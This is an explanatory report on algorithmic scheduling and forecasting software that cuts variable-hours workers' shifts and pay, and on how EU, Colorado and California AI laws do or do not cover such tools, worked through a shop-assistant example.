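# Low-risk AI tools that decide workers' hours, pay and dismissal

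## Management software at work and the laws that sort AI by use

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to do all or part of a manager's work of instructing, scheduling, monitoring or evaluating people. Several governments now have laws on AI in employment, and many of these laws impose duties for listed uses such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. They tend to regulate software sold for scheduling or "workflow management" more lightly, or not at all, because lawmakers regard those functions as routine, though they may not be routine for the worker.

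Suppose a shop assistant usually works four eight-hour shifts a week at $18 an hour, on a contract with no guaranteed minimum. Forecasting software predicts a slow week, so scheduling software produces a rota with fewer shifts and gives this assistant two. The store manager approves the rota for all forty staff at once. The assistant loses 16 hours and $288, half the week's pay, but nobody in the shop decided to halve it, and the personnel file has no entry to appeal against. An AI system that recommended halving a named employee's pay would look like exactly what these laws are meant to cover, but one that has the same effect through a rota is much harder to classify.

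Four functions of such software affect hours, pay and dismissal. Forecasting software estimates how much work there will be, such as how many customers will enter a shop in each half-hour of next Saturday. Scheduling and task-allocation software divides the work among people, for example by drafting the rota or assigning the next delivery to a courier. Monitoring software records what people do, such as the seconds between one parcel and the next on a warehouse scanner. Evaluation software turns records into a judgment, such as a ranking of call-centre agents that marks the bottom five for a manager's attention. A single product may perform several of these functions, using the output of one as the input to the next. In the shop, the forecast reduced the total hours, and the scheduling software then determined whose hours were cut.

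### What managers report

Some of the broadest figures on these tools come from an employer survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the survey, and *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) gives the full results. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 specific uses of software. Four of the uses involve instructing workers (for example, by allocating schedules), seven involve monitoring them, and four involve evaluating them. A firm counted as an adopter if it had a tool for at least one of the 15. The list does not include forecasting, the function that did the damage in the shop.

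| Managers whose firms use the tools | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also use more of these tools at once. Over three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, while most Japanese adopters had only one type. Across all six countries, tools used to punish poor performance were less common (14%) than tools used to reward good performance (23%). The OECD interprets this as part of a wider pattern in which firms outside the United States hold back from tools that collect sensitive data or affect access to work and pay. It mentions regulation, attitudes and negotiation with staff as possible reasons. But the pattern depends on which tools are considered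 consequential. Schedule allocation is classed as instruction, the most common category in Europe, yet in a job with variable hours the schedule determines how much a worker earns.

These adoption rates are high partly because the definition includes software that only collects data about workers, even if nothing processes the data afterwards. An electronic time clock could be enough for a firm to count as an adopter. Other surveys give much lower numbers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) compares the OECD results with a 2024 European survey of enterprises that put use at 14.5% of firms, and a Eurobarometer survey with an average of 51.3%. It urges caution with all of them because they differ in wording, practices covered and respondents. It is probably safe to conclude that some software of this kind is common in large parts of the economy, but the adoption rates do not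 show how much of it helps set workers' hours.

Sixty per cent of managers surveyed by the OECD said that management software improved the quality of their decisions, which they attributed to having more information, speed and autonomy. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduce bias, whereas European and Japanese managers more often saw no effect or a net increase.

Nearly two-thirds of the managers who use the tools also reported at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong (28%), followed by being unable to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health (27% each). If managers cannot tell who answers for a bad rota, the workers on it have little chance of finding out. Almost nine in ten managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel,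 and almost two-thirds said it consulted workers. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that these consultations mainly reached managers.

A survey of managers records which tools a firm has and how one supervisor feels about them, but it cannot show how those tools affect workers because it does not track their hours, wages or employment over time. The share of firms using a tool also does not show how many workers it affects, since a firm may use it in only one department. And a manager may honestly report better decisions while staff lose shifts, because the manager sees matching staffing to demand as an improvement.

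Surveys of workers are less encouraging. *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani, 2026), which uses the AIM-WORK survey from the European Commission's research centre, links algorithmic management to more intense work. It also finds that exposure to several practices together tends to reinforce the negative outcomes, though results vary a great deal between countries. A Norwegian survey by Hilde Nagell, summarised by the think tank FEPS, associates the tools with heavier workloads, less autonomy and lower job security, and suggests that whether this happens depends greatly on workplace conditions. These are associations, and firms that already drive their staff hard may be the ones that buy the software. Work intensity is also distinct from hours and pay, which need separate evidence.

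### Why the laws sort AI by use

Legal duties on software cost money because someone has to test the system, document it, explain it to the people it affects and find staff to review its output. If a law required all this of every AI tool, a spell-checker would go through the same process as a program that screens job applicants, and inspectors would spend much of their time on paperwork for tools like spell-checkers. Legislators therefore concentrate the duties on uses where they expect serious harm. They do this through use-case tiers, which are legal categories that set the duties on a system by its purpose.

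The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that the EU lists only a limited set of uses as high-risk to keep the rules "targeted and proportionate" and spare most AI systems, even those in sensitive areas, an unnecessary burden. They add that employment is on the list because systems that manage workers can decisively influence their livelihoods, career prospects and rights, and can lead to discrimination.

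The concern about cost has some basis. When EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, they conceded in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Sorting AI by use also lets a vendor work out its obligations before it sells a product, without waiting to see what the product does in different workplaces.

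Sorting AI by use depends on the assumption that a tool's stated use is a good guide to the harm it can do. This is reasonable for software that screens applicants, since nearly every mistake deprives someone of a chance at a job. The assumption is weaker for scheduling software. The same program may only move lunch breaks in an office where salaries are fixed, but in a shop where hours vary, it may determine whether workers earn enough to pay their rent.

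### Three regimes

The laws of the European Union, Colorado and California all sort AI by use, and each has its own name for the decisions that trigger duties. This report uses "covered decision" for all of them. The laws also split responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it and in the workplace is usually the employer.

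The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists employment among the eight areas in its high-risk tier. Besides recruitment, the employment entry covers AI systems intended for decisions on the terms of work, promotion or termination, for allocating tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or for monitoring and evaluating performance. An exemption called the filter applies to some listed systems that do only limited procedural or preparatory work. High-risk systems are allowed, but before one goes on the market, its provider must make sure that it performs accurately, that its risks have been assessed and reduced, and that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires employers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and inform workers and their representatives before using it at work.

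These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for employment and the other listed uses, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The same paper records that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for them, and under Article 111(2) of the Act the duties apply to them only once their design changes significantly. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines for consultation on which systems count as high-risk. They indicate how regulators think but do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

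Colorado's first law, passed in 2024, was broader. It would have required employers that used AI as a substantial factor in employment decisions to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments, review their tools every year and report discriminatory outcomes to the state's attorney general. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which drops all four duties, according to Argento, Gordon and Wang (2026) in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*.

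The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly retains rights to notice and review. From 1 January 2027 an employer must tell people when it uses automated decision-making technology to influence a covered decision. If the decision goes against someone, the employer has thirty days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The worker can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, though the employer must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Vendors must give employers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations, and both must keep records for at least three years. Workers cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and in most cases must first allow sixty days to fix the violation.

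The bill also excludes "routine scheduling" and "workflow management" from covered decisions, but only if the activity does not materially influence matters such as pay or access to work. Argento and colleagues, who advise employers, mention the exclusion but not the condition, and many employers may read the bill the same way.

California acted through its privacy law, approving regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency on 23 September 2025, according to Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025). They bind for-profit businesses that have gross annual revenues above $26.6 million or handle large volumes of personal data. The employment law firm Littler notes that they protect independent contractors as well as employees. Colorado's law excludes contractors. California's list of covered decisions also extends further into day-to-day management. Alongside hiring,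 pay, promotion and termination, it includes the "allocation or assignment of work", according to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*. However, the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, so a scheduling tool may fall outside the definition if a manager approves the rota.

Since 1 January 2026, employers covered by the Californian rules have had to assess the privacy risks of such tools and of systematic monitoring that infers things like work performance. From 1 January 2027 they must also give notice before using a tool and, on request, explain its logic and how its output affected the person. Workers also get a right to opt out, but Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists exceptions for hiring, pay and the allocation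 of work, provided that the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. California therefore treats work allocation as a serious matter but withholds the opt-out, the strongest of the new rights, when a tool passes those two tests.

### Software that is not AI

The AI Act sorts tools by use only if they first meet its definition of an AI system, and much management software does not. The Act defines an AI system by its capacity to infer, from the input it receives, how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. Suppose the shop's head office has written a rule that removes one person from the tills when the forecast for an afternoon falls below 400 customers. A scheduling program that applies this rule is ordinary software, so the high-risk list does not cover it. If the vendor replaces the fixed threshold with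 a model trained on three years of sales, the program probably becomes an AI system, even though the assistant loses the same shifts.

According to the OECD, laws on AI, including the EU's, cover only some algorithmic management tools. European workers whose schedules come from simpler programs still have other protections, including data protection law and national employment law, but they do not get the testing, documentation and oversight that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Those requirements might make a program that follows a long list of rules cheaper to sell than a trained model, though nobody seems to have shown that vendors choose such programs for that reason.

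Colorado avoids the problem by defining ADMT without mentioning AI. The term means technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output that helps "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The definition covers a rule-based scheduler that works from names, availability and past shifts, and would also cover much decades-old payroll and time-recording software. The legislature excluded some everyday tools by name, including calculators, databases, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

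California's regulators took a similar course. A commenter warned that removing the term "AI" from the draft would let companies escape the rules by calling their algorithms AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition, including technology that uses AI. Even a spreadsheet can qualify if it replaces human judgment, according to the National Law Review. An early draft included the example of a spreadsheet analysis that determines who gets promoted, but the agency left it out of the final text.

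Both states' definitions still require personal data, but a forecast of next Saturday's customers may use till receipts, the weather and the school calendar, with no information about any employee. Taken alone, such a forecast would probably fall outside both definitions, although it determines how many hours there are to share out. The laws would apply only at the next step, when the scheduling software assigns those hours to named workers, and only if a rota counts as a decision about the people on it.

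## What counts as a decision about a worker

A rota that cuts the shop assistant's week from 32 hours to 16 affects that worker, but whether it counts as a decision about them depends on the wording of each law. The definitions in the EU, Colorado and California are wide enough to cover the cut, but they leave employers some room to argue that it falls outside.

### The EU draft

The AI Act's employment entry depends on the word "decision", which the Act does not define. The European Commission proposes in its draft guidelines to read it "in a functional, rather than a formalistic sense". On this reading, a decision is any act or omission attributable to the employer that materially affects the worker's contractual position or how they work. A decision need not amend the contract. Operational choices also count if they materially affect essential rights and obligations under the contract,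 as do choices that a manager formally makes while relying heavily on the software.

The draft includes omissions because EU equality law already does, and it cites two Court of Justice cases on failures to promote. This matters for scheduling, where the harm often comes from an omission. If software never offers a worker a Saturday shift, it has issued no instruction about that worker, but the omission could still be a decision by the employer.

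The "terms" of a working relationship are its fundamental elements, those without which one side might not have agreed to it. The draft mentions pay entitlements, working time, leave and rest periods. Its examples of decisions on such terms are refusing a request for leave and making "a significant change to regular working hours".

The Commission uses the word "significant" to avoid covering every managerial adjustment. Assigning office space is not significant, nor is moving a lunch break within a shift, as long as the worker's total break time stays the same. The draft does not specify how large a change in working hours must be to count. Halving a worker's weekly hours would surely be significant, but it is hard to say whether a cut from 32 hours to 28 would be.

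The assistant's contract guarantees no minimum hours, and the draft excludes decisions that do not materially alter rights or obligations arising from "the underlying contract or work relationship". An employer could therefore argue that cutting the assistant's hours alters no right, because it never promised any hours. The better reading still seems to be that the draft covers the cut, because it puts substance before form and the word "regular" describes the pattern someone actually works. If the employer's argument succeeded, workers with the fewest guaranteed hours would have the least protection from the software that allocates their hours.

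The draft gives the example of an AI scheduler in a retail or logistics company that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts and ratings. Workers at the bottom may get fewer shifts. The Commission classifies this scheduler as high-risk mainly because it evaluates workers and assigns shifts according to their behaviour. The example doesn't show whether a scheduler that cuts hours using only a sales forecast and staff availability would also be high-risk. That tool would have to qualify as high-risk by meeting the definition of a decision.

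The Commission could still change the wording of the draft guidelines. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July 2026 as the last day for comments, and no adopted version seems to have appeared by early December. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national market surveillance authorities are likely to follow the guidelines.

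### Colorado's "routine scheduling" clause

Colorado starts by defining a covered decision broadly, as a "decision, determination, or action" about a person that relates to their access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for one of several areas of life, including employment. Because the definition includes actions, a rota can be covered even if nobody deliberated over it.

The Colorado General Assembly then narrowed the definition with a list of exclusions. One exempts minor or routine matters, such as "routine scheduling" and "workflow management", as long as they "do not materially influence" a person's eligibility, selection, compensation or access to an opportunity.

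The law firm Seyfarth lists scheduling, without conditions, among the "low-risk functions" that fall outside Colorado's rules. One possible defense of this reading is that the legislature named routine scheduling because it had already judged scheduling harmless. Naming it would seem to achieve little if employers still had to check each rota for its effect on pay.

The text better supports applying the condition to the examples, which would exclude scheduling only when it does not materially change pay or access to work. "Including" normally introduces members of the class just described, which here is processes without material influence. The neighbouring exclusions for advertising, search and content moderation also support this reading. They have no conditions attached, so the legislature knew how to write an unconditional exclusion but did not write one for scheduling.

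The examples also still serve a purpose on this reading. A covered decision is one that "relates to" compensation or access, which is a very loose connection. Moving a shift from Tuesday morning to Tuesday afternoon relates to paid work but doesn't change the week's pay, and the clause confirms that the employer does not have to give notice of the move.

Even if the condition governs, an employer could argue that "compensation" means the hourly rate, which stays at $18, and not the week's earnings, which fall by $288. The bill does not define "compensation". It does define "materially influence", but only for the effect of a tool's output on a covered decision. Applying that definition to the scheduling clause would be circular, because that clause determines whether there is a covered decision. A court would probably rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, under which a process that halves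 someone's earnings materially influences their compensation.

Even if the law covers a cut, the assistant may not be entitled to an explanation or a human review. Those rights arise only after an "adverse outcome", which includes a decision that "materially reduces" compensation. The size of the cut therefore matters twice in Colorado, and a court could find a modest cut large enough that the rota is not routine but too small to be an adverse outcome.

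The attorney general's draft rules of 11 August 2026 do not resolve the dispute over scheduling. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) keep the statute's definition of "consequential decision", the state's term for a covered decision. The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft proposes detailed standards for when a tool materially influences a decision, but those standards matter only if the decision is covered.

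The draft gives more detail on what the assistant would receive if the law applied. The employer would have to give specific reasons for the cut, and couldn't just cite internal standards or policies. If a score was one of the main reasons, the employer would have to disclose it and identify the personal data behind it. The Colorado Department of Law also gives examples of reductions to an existing energy subsidy or scholarship, and requires the notice to state when the reduction takes effect. A cut in an employee's hours is more like these cases than like a rejected job application, which gives some support to the view that it can be an adverse outcome.

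The Colorado Attorney General's office took comments until 26 October and must adopt rules before the law takes effect, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### California's list

California's regulators avoided much of this uncertainty by listing the allocation or assignment of work as a significant decision, with no exclusion for routine scheduling. The list also includes compensation, which covers salary, hourly pay, pay per assignment, bonuses and other benefits, according to a 2026 paper by Ellie Spangler for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank. A rota that cuts someone from four shifts to two allocates work, so the rules seem to cover it if the software replaces or substantially replaces the manager's judgment.

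The wide definition helps the assistant less than it might seem to, because the exception to the opt-out covers work allocation and pay. An employer that uses the tool solely for that purpose would meet the exception's conditions if the forecast is accurate and the tool cuts hours without unlawful discrimination. Those conditions give workers some protection against faulty or discriminatory tools, but they do not help someone who loses hours because of an accurate forecast.

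The practical argument for the exception is that shifts on a rota have to fit together, so a manager cannot easily schedule one of forty staff by hand while software schedules the rest. The Roosevelt Institute objects that employers judge whether their own tools meet the conditions, and that workers cannot contest the result. Where the opt-out still applies, the employer may instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer.

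Workers can still ask how the tool reached a decision about them, but this right is weaker for workers who are often subject to its decisions. The Roosevelt Institute reports that if an employer uses the technology to make decisions about the same worker more than four times in twelve months, it may replace the explanation of a particular decision with a statistical summary. A weekly rota reaches that point in its fifth week. According to the institute, the summary describes how the system treated similar workers on average, which would not tell a worker why two of their shifts disappeared in a particular week. Fifty-two separate explanations a year might not be much use either. A summary of the worker's own hours over the year would be just as short and would show whether those hours were falling.

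Size matters more in the EU and Colorado than in California, as a comparison with a much smaller cut shows.

| | EU draft guidelines | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a decision | An act or omission with a material effect on terms such as pay or working time | A decision, determination or action relating to access to work or compensation | Allocating work or setting pay, among other listed decisions |
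| What drops out | Day-to-day adjustments below a threshold of significance | Routine processes that do not materially influence pay or access | No exclusion for routine scheduling |
| Cut from 32 hours to 16 | Probably covered, though less clearly if the contract guarantees no hours | Probably covered, if the condition governs the scheduling exclusion | Covered, if the software replaces or substantially replaces the manager's judgment |
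| Cut from 32 hours to 31.5 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Apparently covered, on the same condition |

### How small changes add up

Suppose the scheduling software takes another half-hour off the assistant's weekly hours each week for 32 weeks. The assistant ends up on 16 hours, the same as after the single large cut, and has lost $4,752 in wages over that time. No single step takes more than $9 off the weekly pay or about 3% off the previous week's hours.

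Cases like this are the basis of a general argument against laws that regulate decisions:

1. Legal duties attach to a decision about a worker.
2. Tools that run continuously make many small adjustments instead of one large one.
3. No adjustment is significant enough by itself to be a covered decision.
4. So a tool can greatly change a worker's hours, pay or prospects without any covered decision.

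The Roosevelt Institute makes a version of this argument against California's rules, which it says assume that automated tools "culminate in specific employment events". Under continuous automated management, it argues, workers often cannot tell when a tool began to shape their opportunities or which output harmed them, so they have no particular decision to challenge. The right to an explanation has the same limit, because it covers separate decisions and does not tell workers how outputs accumulate into one.

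In the EU, only some duties depend on a decision about a worker. The European Commission treats monitoring and evaluating workers as a high-risk category of its own, whether or not the results affect pay or working time. An AI system that its provider intends for rating couriers on deliveries per hour is therefore high-risk, and nobody has to identify a decision that follows from the rating. California also requires risk assessments for some systematic monitoring. Colorado's law comes closest to imposing duties only on decisions, because it depends on a covered decision throughout.

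However, the EU's monitoring category does not help the assistant if the scheduler uses only sales forecasts and availability and does not monitor anyone. EU coverage of that kind of tool also depends on whether there is a decision.

Some of these tools certainly work by small adjustments, but there is little evidence on how many do. The Roosevelt Institute cites the OECD's survey of managers, which cannot show whether the tools take effect gradually or all at once.

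The description fits software that changes pay with every ride better than it fits a rota, which a manager publishes on a known date. It fits dismissal even less well. In another of the European Commission's examples, an online tutoring platform suspends a teacher's account for a month if their performance score stays below four out of five for three weeks in a row, and closes it permanently if low ratings continue. The score builds up gradually, but the teacher can identify and challenge the suspension and the closure. When monitoring leads to dismissal, the harder problem is usually establishing how much the earlier records influenced it.

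Whether each adjustment is insignificant depends on the point of comparison. In week 16 the assistant works half an hour less than in week 15, but eight hours less than the original 32. The EU draft refers to "regular working hours", which suggests a comparison with the original pattern. On that basis, the change becomes significant long before the assistant is down to 16 hours. An employer might reply that the regular week had itself shrunk to about 24 hours by week 16. Accepting that argument would let any employer avoid the threshold by cutting hours slowly, but the draft does not rule it out because it sets no starting point for the comparison.

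The Roosevelt Institute's claim that continuous tools make no significant decisions looks wrong for rotas in California, where the list of significant decisions includes allocating work and sets no minimum change. The claim is stronger for scores and alerts that allocate nothing by themselves. It is also hard to reconcile with the Institute's complaint about averaged explanations. By the Institute's own account, employers may use averages only after more than four decisions about the same worker, and an output too small to be a decision should not count towards the four. Workers could still lose either way, because they have no right to an explanation of outputs that are not decisions and may get only an averaged explanation of frequent outputs that are.

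**Does the conclusion follow?** Only if the law cannot add small effects together. The European Commission's draft does add them in places:

- Lengthy or frequent suspensions from a platform may have effects similar to termination.
- Several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A vendor therefore cannot escape the high-risk tier just by splitting a scheduling product into modules.
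- A ride-hailing system that adjusts drivers' pay in real time is high-risk, and the draft does not ask whether the adjustment on any one ride was significant.

The same reasoning could apply to hours that shrink over several months, but the draft's paragraphs on working time do not mention this.

A larger decision usually lies behind the small ones. In the shop, someone at head office chose the software and set the ratio of staff hours to expected sales. The Roosevelt Institute makes a similar point about machine-learning systems, whose designers use their own judgment to choose the training data and the outcomes to pursue. But in Colorado, at least, a covered decision has to be about a particular person, and head office may have been thinking only about a budget.

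### The case for a threshold

Without some threshold, every rota, seating plan and change of lunch break that involved an AI tool could carry legal duties. A shop with forty staff and a weekly rota makes forty allocations of hours a week. If a quarter of them gave someone fewer hours than the week before, and each reduction required an explanation, the manager would have to send ten explanations a week. Many would go to people who had asked for the time off. Workers would soon stop reading them and might miss an important one.

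This is a good objection to duties that apply to each decision, such as Colorado's requirement to give explanations. It is weaker against the EU's high-risk requirements, most of which apply to the system as a whole. A vendor does not have to document its scheduler again each time a shop publishes a rota. A lower threshold would still add to the burden, because it would bring more products into the high-risk tier, including some that only move lunch breaks.

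Legislators could also keep a threshold but apply it to the total change over a period. Employers already record hours to run the payroll. A law could require them to compare each worker's average weekly hours over twelve weeks with the average for the previous twelve, and to explain any fall of more than a fifth. Both numbers are illustrative. For the assistant who loses half an hour every week, the average drops from 32 hours to 28.75 in the first twelve weeks, a fall of about 10%. In the next twelve it drops to 22.75, a fall of about 21%, which the employer would have to explain.

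That is rather late, because by week 24 the assistant is down to 20 hours and has lost $2,700. A limit of a tenth would just catch the decline in the first twelve weeks, but it would also catch more shops that become quieter after Christmas. A workable rule would also need to deal with employers who try to stay just below the limit, and with reductions that have nothing to do with the software because people take leave, turn down shifts or ask to work less. Even so, a late explanation is better than none, and the assistant would get none if the legal test compared each rota only with the one before.

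Individual totals would also not show a loss spread across the workforce. If the software cuts one hour a week from each of the forty workers' schedules, the shop has removed the equivalent of a full-time job. The Roosevelt Institute recommends that unions pool the information their members obtain under California's rules, since ten thousand requests could reveal patterns that no single worker could see.

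## How demand forecasts and schedules set working hours

In jobs with variable hours, a cut to someone's hours often starts with a forecast of fewer customers. The employer converts that forecast into a total number of working hours and only later divides them among individual workers.

### From forecast to rota

The process usually starts with a forecast of sales or footfall, the number of people who come into the shop. According to *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018), retailers' finance departments take the figure for the same week of the previous year and adjust it for factors such as business trends and the weather. Suppose the finance department expects 1,200 customers next week at a small shop with ten staff, who all earn $18 an hour.

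The retailer then applies a labour standard, which is a ratio of staff time to expected business. This shop allows one hour of labour for every six customers, so the store manager may schedule up to 200 hours in total, which is the shop's hours budget. Some retailers also allow hours for work that does not depend on the number of customers, as the clothing chain Gap did when Williams and colleagues ran an experiment there. This allowance reduces the effect of a low forecast, but the example leaves it out.

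Managers have good reasons to stay within the budget. One at Gap described district-wide emails that highlighted overspending stores in red. Williams and colleagues also cite a survey at another retailer in which 83% of store managers considered it very important to stay within their hours, while 60% said the same about having the right mix of skills in the store.

The next step is a shift pattern, which sets how many people the shop needs at each time of day and for how long. The software then assigns people to shifts. In the process Williams and colleagues describe, full-time staff get their hours first, and part-timers share the rest according to their availability, the times they have said they can work. Part-timers usually offer more time than the shop needs, so they can keep certain days free but cannot be sure of getting shifts on the others.

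The rota can change after the manager publishes it. Gap's store managers blamed many late changes on head office, which moved promotions and sent inaccurate delivery figures. One had to cut hours when the size of a delivery changed, and another added 100 to 150 hours at four days' notice before a visit by company leaders. Other changes happen on the day, for example when a manager sends someone home early because the shop is quiet.

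Suppose the forecast falls by a tenth, to 1,080 customers. The hours budget falls to 180, and four five-hour shifts disappear. The scheduling software takes all four from the two workers with the narrowest availability, so each loses ten hours. One of them drops from 24 hours and $432 to 14 hours and $252. A 10% fall in expected customers has cut this worker's pay for the week by 42%. If everyone had lost a tenth of their hours, this worker would have lost $43.20 instead of $180.

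### The assignment problem

Assigning people to shifts is an optimisation problem: the program looks for the cheapest arrangement that meets a set of conditions. A simple version is:

Minimise Σᵢ Σₛ wᵢ hₛ xᵢₛ

subject to:

- Σᵢ xᵢₛ ≥ rₛ for every shift s (cover)
- xᵢₛ ≤ aᵢₛ for every worker i and shift s (availability)
- mᵢ ≤ Σₛ hₛ xᵢₛ ≤ Mᵢ for every worker i (minimum and maximum hours)

The program sets each xᵢₛ, which is 1 if worker i works shift s and 0 if not. The worker's hourly wage is wᵢ and the length of the shift is hₛ, so the first line adds up the wages for all shifts. The cover condition requires at least rₛ people on shift s. In the availability condition, aᵢₛ is 1 if the worker has offered to work that shift and 0 if not. The last condition keeps each person's weekly hours between mᵢ and Mᵢ, where mᵢ is zero for someone with no guaranteed hours.

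Commercial products take more into account. Legion's *Streamlining Retail Operations with AI Employee Scheduling*, a page from a software vendor, lists workers' preferences and skills, staffing rules and labour law alongside availability and budgets. Some scheduling tools also use productivity or reliability scores for workers.

In the simple version, the forecast affects only rₛ. When the forecast falls to 1,080 customers, the shop needs four fewer shifts, although nothing about any worker has changed.

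Minimising cost does not explain why the same two people lose all the hours that are cut. Everyone earns $18 an hour and the shop needs 180 hours, so every rota that exactly covers them costs $3,240. The employer saves $360 whoever loses the shifts. When many rotas tie for the lowest cost, the choice could depend on a rule the vendor added or just on the order in which the program searches. Suppose this vendor's program first gives shifts to the people who can work at the most times, because a manager can move them more easily when a colleague is ill. The two workers with the narrowest availability then get the remaining hours, and there are fewer of these when the forecast is low.

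Different settings would cut different people's hours. If two long-serving workers earned $20 an hour and colleagues could cover for them, a scheduler set to minimise cost would cut their shifts first, because that would save another $40. A worker guaranteed 20 hours could not drop from 24 to 14. Narrow availability can even protect someone, such as the only person who will work on Sunday evenings.

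Workers only partly choose their availability, which also depends on school timetables, childcare and other jobs. In the survey at Gap, 49% of part-time staff had a second job. Williams and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who cannot count on more hours take on other commitments and then have to refuse extra shifts. If the worker in the example takes an evening job to replace the lost $180, their availability narrows further, and they may lose more shifts the next time the forecast is low.

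### The personal-data requirement

Colorado and California count a tool as automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it uses personal data, so a footfall forecast probably doesn't qualify in either state. The shop could therefore lose 20 staff hours before either state's rules apply.

| Step | Result after the lower forecast | Needs data about individual workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1,080 customers | No |
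| Labour standard | One hour for every six customers | No |
| Hours budget | 180 hours | No |
| Shift pattern | Four fewer five-hour shifts | No |
| Assignment | One worker drops from 24 hours to 14 | Yes |
| Same-day change | A named person goes home early | Usually |

Many vendors sell forecasting and scheduling as one product, and a court might treat the whole product as a single technology. The law would then cover the forecast too, because the scheduling module uses workers' names and availability. The Colorado General Assembly partly adopted this approach by counting as a developer anyone who makes a component designed or marketed for use in a covered ADMT. A company that sells forecasts for use in a scheduler might therefore have to give employers documentation. But the bill does not define where one technology ends and another begins. If a retailer's finance department produces the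 forecast and a separate program draws up the rota, the retailer has a good argument that only the scheduling program is ADMT.

Even if Colorado's law covered the forecast, the worker would have little control over it. The right to correct errors applies to personal data, and the bill does not require employers to correct predictions. If a faulty door counter had missed 120 customers and wrongly lowered the forecast from 1,200 to 1,080, the worker could not use this right to correct the forecast, though they could correct a mistake in their recorded availability.

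Human review has a similar limit. The bill requires the reviewer to have authority to change the decision about the worker, but not the hours budget. A store manager who restored the worker's ten hours would have to take them from colleagues or exceed the 180 hours budgeted.

California's right to an explanation might be more useful here. According to Akin Gump, information about a tool's logic may include "the parameters that generated the outputs". The 180-hour total is arguably such a parameter, so a worker who asked about the rota might learn that the budget had fallen. The employer could still withhold trade secrets, and Williams and colleagues describe the formulas that turn expected sales into hours as proprietary.

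The personal-data requirement can also produce arbitrary results. Suppose one retailer predicts footfall from a door counter and another from the shopping histories of named loyalty-card holders. Both tools could predict 1,080 customers and lead the retailer to cut a worker's schedule by ten hours, but only the second processes personal data. Although that data is about customers, Colorado's definition does not expressly require it to be about the person the decision affects, so the second tool might be ADMT while the first is not.

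There is still a reasonable case for the requirement. Businesses use sales forecasts to order stock, plan deliveries and borrow money, and nearly all of these uses eventually affect someone's work. A law that covered every such forecast would have almost no limit. The use of personal data is a fairly clear test of when employers' duties begin, and the assignment of shifts is the first point at which a particular worker can identify a loss. The drawback is that the law does not regulate how an employer sets total hours.

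The EU's AI Act can apply to systems that do not use personal data, but its high-risk list does not include predicting footfall. A forecast that feeds directly into a scheduler might still be covered, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, systems with joint outputs are assessed together.

### How much hours vary

The Shift Project, a research group based at Harvard and Berkeley, surveys workers at large American service companies. *Unpredictable and Unstable* (Bruey, Soto and colleagues, 2026) uses the project's data on fast-food workers in Los Angeles County from 2021 to 2025. It reports an average gap of 13 hours between a worker's busiest and slowest weeks of the past month. At the $20 minimum wage that California has set for large fast-food chains since 2024, those hours are worth $260. The gap was 11 hours for retail workers in the county, many of whom are now protected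 by a local scheduling law.

The fast-food workers often learned their hours late, and the hours then changed:

- 59% had less than two weeks' notice of their schedule, including 27% who had less than one week.
- 27% had at least one shift cancelled in the past month.
- 70% had a last-minute change to the timing or length of a shift.
- 40% worked at least one on-call shift, for which they had to stay free without knowing whether the employer would need them.

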